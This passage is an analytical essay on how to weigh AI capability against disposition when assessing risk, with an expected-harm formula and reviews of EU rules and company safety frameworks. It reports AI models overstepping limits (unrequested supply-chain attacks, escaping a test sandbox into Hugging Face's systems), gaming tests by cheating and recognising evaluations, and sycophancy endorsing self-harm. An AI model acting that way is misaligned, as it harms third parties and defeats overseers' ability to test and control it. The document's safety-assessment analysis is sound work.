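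Serious misconduct can be much rarer than that. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is roughly one in 1,600 tasks. A test of 300 runs would miss conduct that rare about five times in six.

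More runs make an estimate more precise, and AISI has released a tool that reduces the number needed by continuing a test only where the estimate is still uncertain. But repetition can't reveal a tendency that the test never triggers. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. Adding runs that all look supervised would not reveal that tendency.

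### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators therefore need to know whether their tests look like tests to the model. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. When the models could reason before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The models probably suspected a test at least this often, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

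The researchers also asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of AISI staff using a coding assistant. When the simulated jobs were ordinary, the models did little better than chance, and the best got 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The models found the sabotage scenarios easier to identify. It seems that the simulation had become realistic enough, and that the models recognized these tests by the job involved.

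That is hard to fix, because few models yet do the high-stakes work that evaluators most want to test. It may also matter less than it seems, because a model might be just as suspicious of the same job in real life, in which case its behaviour under suspicion is what evaluators want to measure. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not notice one unprompted, or behave better because of it. But in AISI's later round, all the models could reliably identify the tests when asked, so we can't rule out that their clean records were partly due to recognising the tests.

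A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. In another AISI exercise, seven models had access to the live internet while attacking a simulated network. Scientific American reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI wasn't sure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. A model that breaks into a computer it thinks is imaginary has shown poor judgement, but perhaps not the willingness to harm people that the act would otherwise suggest. OpenAI notes that the actions may also have happened because nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

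### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, AISI published a comparison of models, conducted entirely in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the main results. AISI tested Astra before its release, with its usual cyberattack filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

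Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI's own test ranks the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

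Both results can be correct, because the two organisations tested the models in different circumstances. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI's training fixed the known failures but left the underlying problem, and says that the evidence is hard to explain any other way. That goes too far, because a difference in tasks or instructions could also produce opposite rankings. The post itself cites a figure of up to 12% for Astra from other AISI simulations, in which it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. An assessor can't sensibly ask which model is "more likely to overstep" without specifying the situation.

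Ability may explain part of AISI's result, because its figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but the first succeeded almost every time and the second in about a fifth of its attempts. They would complete attacks in roughly 29% and 6% of runs, even though they were equally willing.

There is reason to think the two models differ in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which the models were told to attack a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. That was a different task, so it doesn't show how often Sol tried and failed in the September comparison. AISI also found that Astra took several kinds of unsanctioned attack actions more often than the older models, including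 creating fake identities, which takes much less skill than completing an attack. So Astra was probably more inclined to overstep in those simulations, but the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3 shouldn't be read as the difference in inclination.

Reporting attempts separately from completed attacks would help measure disposition, but a weak model may make no attempt because it fails to recognize that an attack is possible. GPT-5.5's result of zero could reflect a disposition to stay within the limits of its task or an inability to get past them. If it reflects inability, a new tool or a little more training could change the result without changing the model's disposition.

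## Deciding when a capability finding is enough

An assessor who has separately estimated how often a system attempts harm and how often its attempts succeed can combine the two figures to predict how much harm it will do. She can then check whether the capability finding was enough by asking whether she would have made the same prediction from it alone.

### Expected harm

A simple formula for the prediction is:

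*expected harm = occasions × chance of an attempt × chance of success × damage*

An occasion is any situation where the harm could happen, such as one session with a coding assistant. The chance of success is the chance that an attempt leads to harm, and the damage is the average harm per success. Capability affects the chance of success and often the damage, because a skilled intruder can take more than a clumsy one. The chance of an attempt depends on governing dispositions. Like the earlier table of wills, the formula multiplies capacity by disposition, but it uses frequencies that somebody could in principle count.

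Suppose two coding systems, F and G, each run for a million sessions, and every successful break-in does the same damage. F attempts a break-in once in a million sessions and succeeds in 90% of attempts. G attempts one once in ten thousand sessions and succeeds in 30% of attempts. A malicious user who could override the systems' dispositions would make either one attempt a break-in every session.

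| | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, left to itself | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| G, left to itself | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| F, overridden in every session | 1,000,000 | 90% | 900,000 |
| G, overridden in every session | 1,000,000 | 30% | 300,000 |

Left to itself, G does about 33 times as much harm as F, although it is only a third as good at breaking in. When malicious users make every attempt certain, the ranking reverses and F does three times as much harm as G. (F's figure of 0.9 is an average, not a 90% chance of trouble. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 59%.)

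Most systems will have some malicious users and many ordinary ones. If malicious users override the system in 10 of the million sessions, F causes about 10 break-ins and G about 33. If they override it in 100 sessions, F causes about 91 and G about 60. The two systems cause the same number of break-ins when about 49 sessions are overridden, or roughly one in 20,000. So the assessor can't say which system is more dangerous until she has some idea of who will use them and how easily those users can override the systems.

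Each total is the harm from malicious users plus the harm from the system's own initiative, calculated separately. A single calculation with an average chance of an attempt would give the same total here, but it would hide the fact that better vetting of users reduces only the harm from malicious users. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about much larger disasters, warning that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula would obscure important differences between the ways harm can happen.

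The chance of success must also be measured over the attempts the system actually makes. Suppose half of all sessions involve old software, which a system can break into 80% of the time, and half involve new software, which it can never break into. If it attacked in every session, it would succeed 40% of the time. But if it attacks only old software, it will succeed 80% of the time, and a prediction based on the 40% average will include only half as many break-ins as it should.

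### When the ability is missing

If a system can't cause a particular harm, the expected harm is zero, whatever the system's dispositions or its user's intentions. A capability finding is then enough, provided there is good evidence that the ability is missing. A low score alone isn't enough evidence. The finding must also cover the ability to cause harm, not just the ability to complete the task, because a system that lacks the skill to steal a hospital's records might still crash the hospital's network while trying.

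The people who will use the system must also lack the ability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article by an intern at a Washington research institute, compares a harmful outcome to a gate that people reach by climbing a ladder. They already have some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and AI may add others. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so it brings most people no closer to a bomb.

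The article describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who used only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure. An assessor could reasonably have inferred from the trial that those models gave most novices little practical help, though a trial of that size might miss a modest effect. She couldn't have inferred the same about later models or about a trained team, which already has the laboratory skills.

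A model may also have a dangerous ability but add nothing to what people can get elsewhere. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies this reasoning to model theft. Companies that sign it commit to protecting their most advanced models against theft, but the commitment doesn't cover a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from such a model, so the decision to exempt it doesn't depend on its dispositions.

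The exemption makes sense if the models are compared on the dangerous capability. An overall score would not be enough, because a model that is worse than a downloadable one at most things might still be better at finding flaws in software, and a thief might want it for that reason.

### When people can override the system

Anyone who has a copy of a model can train away its refusals, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that this is cheap with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can also switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't fix weaknesses it discovers later because it no longer hosts the model.

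A finding that a model can do severe harm is therefore enough to rule out relying on its refusals when deciding whether to publish its weights or how well to guard them. The latest *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, recommends testing openly released models by deliberately retraining them for harm. Such tests estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do, which is what matters for a stolen or published copy.

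The finding doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because that also depends on how many people want to do harm and what else they need. The original dispositions also still matter to some users. A school that downloads the model to help mark homework probably won't retrain it, and has good reason to care how it treats pupils.

A model that stays on its developer's servers is an intermediate case. Users can't retrain it freely, but some can find a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing or arranging requests that gets past its safeguards. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but some systems took experts much more effort to jailbreak than others. For some kinds of malicious request, the effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

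Here the chance of an attempt depends on how many malicious users get past the safeguards. Suppose a thousand malicious sessions would each lead F to attempt a break-in without safeguards. If the safeguards stop 99% of these attempts, ten remain and about nine succeed. If they stop only 90%, a hundred remain and about ninety succeed. F's capability is the same in both cases, but the weaker safeguards lead to ten times as much harm.

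The assessor can't estimate the strength of the safeguards from the capability score either. AISI found hardly any relationship between the two, with differences in general capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much work developers put into them.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one underlying model with different safeguards. Results from testing what that model can do without safeguards apply to both products, and a thief who stole the weights of either would get the same capability. But a test of how often Fable refuses malicious requests shows little about Mythos, and vice versa. The two products therefore need one capability assessment and separate assessments of how well each one's safeguards work.

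The EU Code treats such products in much the same way. When it refers to a model in risk assessment, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A developer therefore can't show that a model is safe by testing only its most restricted version.

### When the system acts with little supervision

If a system works for hours without a person approving its steps, it can commit a harmful act that nobody requested. Its own dispositions then determine how likely it is to attempt one, so an assessor who knows only the capabilities of F and G can't tell which is more likely to try.

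The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face illustrates this. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarizes, models taking an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The test was supposed to measure their ability to attack computers, and the incident left little doubt that they had that ability. OpenAI also needed to know whether they would use it outside the test.

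There had been some warning. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had cheated together a few weeks earlier, after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had exploited and resumed training, but this did not remove the models' tendency to look for others.

A capability finding would have been enough to justify stronger containment, since any system that can break into networks might also be able to escape from one. If the containment had held, the models' dispositions would have mattered much less. An assessor can therefore leave dispositions aside when outside controls will stop every harmful attempt. But controls that strict also prevent a system from doing much useful work. A coding agent can't repair a real repository without access to it, and once the agent has access to real systems, its disposition matters again.

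Disposition also has to be assessed when doing the harm takes no special skill. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 episode in which OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that a version of GPT-4o had become far too sycophantic. That version endorsed unhealthy behaviour by some users, including self-harm. Every chatbot can agree with its user, so no test of ability would have identified the dangerous version.

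### Whether dispositions are too unstable to rely on

Some people would object that this approach relies too heavily on tests of disposition. A new instruction, a little retraining or a patient attacker can change what a system does, and the system may behave differently when it detects a test. These critics would say that an assessor should assume the worst about any system's dispositions and base her decision on capability.

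Considerable evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues report that one competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. They also describe an evaluation of a Claude model by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems. Because the model often remarked that it might be in a test, Apollo concluded that the results could not be reliable evidence that the model was aligned.

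A model may act on even a perfectly stable disposition too rarely for tests to detect. After 10,000 clean sessions, F's true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, there would be 300 attempts in a million sessions and about 270 successful break-ins, nine times as many as G. When one success would be a catastrophe, no practical number of clean tests is reassuring enough.

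The objection is therefore right about determined attackers and about harms too severe to risk even once. It is less convincing as a general reason to ignore dispositions, because capability findings aren't very stable either. AISI reports that in late 2024, adding the best available *scaffolding* (software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps) raised the average success rate on a set of coding tasks by almost 40%. The EU Code tells developers to allow a safety margin both for capabilities improving after the assessment and for people finding ways around the safeguards.

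Assuming the worst also leads to bad decisions when nobody is going to override the system. Suppose a regulator bans every system that succeeds in more than half its attempts to break into a network. She bans F and permits G, so she can expect 30 break-ins per million sessions from G instead of 0.9 from F.

A stricter ban would stop both, but it would also stop much useful work, because maintainers and thieves can use the same system to find flaws. CSIS reports that systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The article concludes that policy should not restrict such systems too heavily and should ensure that defenders can use them before attackers do.

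These benefits are a good reason not to limit systems by capability alone, but they don't improve the evidence about dispositions. A developer who doubts that evidence can limit other things, such as the number of users, the tools a system can reach, or the actions it can take without approval. She can also monitor the system after release and withdraw it if its behaviour changes. None of these measures requires her to know the system's disposition exactly.

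Safeguards that will eventually fail can still be worth having. AISI's trends report estimated that open models were 4 to 8 months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues now put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If the safeguards on the leading models hold for most of that time, maintainers can use those models to repair software before attackers have an equally capable system without safeguards. The developer therefore has reason to measure the safeguards even if she expects a similar model without them to be available within a year.

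Bad behaviour in a test is also more informative than good behaviour, which may only mean that the system recognized the test. If a system repeatedly goes beyond what it is allowed to do, the developer knows it tends to do so in at least some circumstances, although she still has to check whether it understood the rules. Bad conduct can therefore be a good reason to hold a system back even when its dispositions are too unstable for good conduct to count for much in favour of releasing it.

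### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act describes most of the factors in the formula. Its *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* says that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and that misuse, the model's autonomy and its access to tools also influence them. Reach corresponds roughly to the number of occasions, and misuse and autonomy affect the chance of an attempt.

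The EU Code divides the sources of risk in a similar way. It lists capabilities, such as attacking computers or planning over long periods, and propensities, such as lawlessness and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. It also lists *affordances*, which include a model's configuration and the circumstances in which people can get and use it. Examples are its tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and how easily someone could steal it or remove its guardrails. Giving a model an internet connection changes its affordances without changing the model. (The philosophers who discuss the affordances of bridges use the word more broadly, for the actions that an object makes more likely.)

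Companies that sign the Code must normally define levels of risk in terms of capability, and they "may additionally" include propensities. But they must also estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, which is hard to do without assessing dispositions as well as capabilities. Without a figure for the chance of an attempt, an assessor can use the formula to calculate only the worst case.

The Code requires more when a company wants lighter treatment for a model on the grounds that it is about as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known differences in propensities, affordances or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. By contrast, the exemption from protecting a model against theft depends only on capability. This difference is justified because a thief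 can replace the dispositions that an ordinary customer relies on.

The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The Code leaves these providers considerable discretion over how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with the same test results might reach different decisions.

### From "necessary" to "useful"

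The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says that to assess how likely dangerous capabilities are to cause harm, it is "necessary" to assess a system's propensities to use them. The same passage in the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) instead calls assessing propensities "also useful". Both editions say that assessing certain hazards requires testing for dangerous capabilities.

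The earlier word is more accurate for the purpose both editions describe. To estimate how likely harm is, an assessor needs to know how likely an attempt is. She can ignore the system's propensities only if somebody else's intentions determine that likelihood, or if an upper limit on the harm is enough for her decision.

The change probably doesn't mean that contributors to the 2026 edition had decided dispositions matter less. The wording on loss of control, where an AI system operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it, moved in the other direction. The 2025 edition said that assessing this risk "depends heavily" on assessing the relevant capabilities, while the 2026 edition says "depends partly". The 2026 edition also names control-undermining propensities among the things researchers most urgently need to assess.

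### Company frameworks

The companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability to decide when further precautions are needed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks specified categories of capability, including biological and chemical ones. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), a model reaches the High level if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and the Critical level if it could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one must also have them during development.

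These levels describe what a model can do, but some of the precautions they trigger address how it behaves. A critic's summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says that High cyber capability requires safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases a model to outsiders. High capability probably also requires safeguards against misalignment if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. This makes sense because outsiders include criminals, while most of a company's own staff don't use its models for attacks.

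Testing capability first saves effort, because nobody needs to study the motives of a system that can't do serious harm. But which systems get further study depends on where the company sets the threshold. G succeeds in only 30% of its attempts, so a company that bases its threshold on success rate might not examine G further, even though it causes 30 break-ins. Giving every widely used model a short test of conduct would make that oversight less likely.

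Choosing which capabilities to track can create gaps too. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying its risks did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that society has to respond to many of the problems of AI persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking them. The danger of persuasion also depends greatly on how honestly a system uses it, so a framework that omits persuasion may miss evidence about both the capability and the system's honesty.

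Google DeepMind has moved in the other direction. A blog post by Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency, quotes the company's announcement and reports that DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation and expanded its provisions for misaligned systems that might "interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". The manipulation level is a capability threshold, while the expanded provisions concern what a system might do with its capabilities.

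Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. A risk report can cover a model's capabilities together with its conduct, safeguards and users, which a single threshold can't do. Relying on these reports also makes the outcome depend more on the company's judgement, and outsiders may find it harder to tell whether the company has followed its own rules.

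A company may not act on a finding even when it is enough to show danger. According to the title of the report on OpenAI's framework, the company says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system. According to Semafor, Anthropic's new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's behaviour may be a reason for a company to accept more risk, but it doesn't make the company's own model safer.

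OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who sees a model described as high-risk should check which definition applies.

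### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which the company published on 18 August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said this evidence and the Hugging Face incident had underlined the growing risks and made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

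A possible finding about capability thus led OpenAI to watch Astra's conduct more closely. OpenAI said it was monitoring Astra for risky actions and signs of misalignment wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors examine the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts dangerous activity. This was a sensible use of a preliminary finding, because Astra could have attempted something harmful during the tests if OpenAI had waited for a definite result before monitoring it.

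OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group. The rating was enough to show that Astra needed strong safeguards, but separate tests were needed to assess whether the restrictions would hold and whether Astra would stay within its instructions. The simulations in which Astra attacked software outside its task were evidence about the second question.

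Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Capability alone can't explain the decision, since OpenAI had already released a model with a Critical rating.

Those internal tests may not show how often GPT-6.1 Astra would overstep in ordinary use. OpenAI could reasonably hold the model back without knowing that rate, because it had found the fault in a highly capable system meant to work with little supervision. OpenAI would need better evidence to release the model later. Fewer violations in the same tests might mean only that the model had learned to pass them, so OpenAI would have to test it in unfamiliar situations and limit what it could do if it overstepped again.
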